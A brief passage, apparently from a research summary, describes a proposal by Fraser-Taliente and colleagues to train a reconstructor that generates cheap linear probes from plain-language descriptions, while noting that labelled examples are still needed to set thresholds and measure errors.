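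Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training the reconstructor to produce probes from descriptions. A developer could then describe a property in words and get a direction that takes as little compute to run as any other linear probe. The developer would still need labelled examples to set the probe's threshold and measure its errors.
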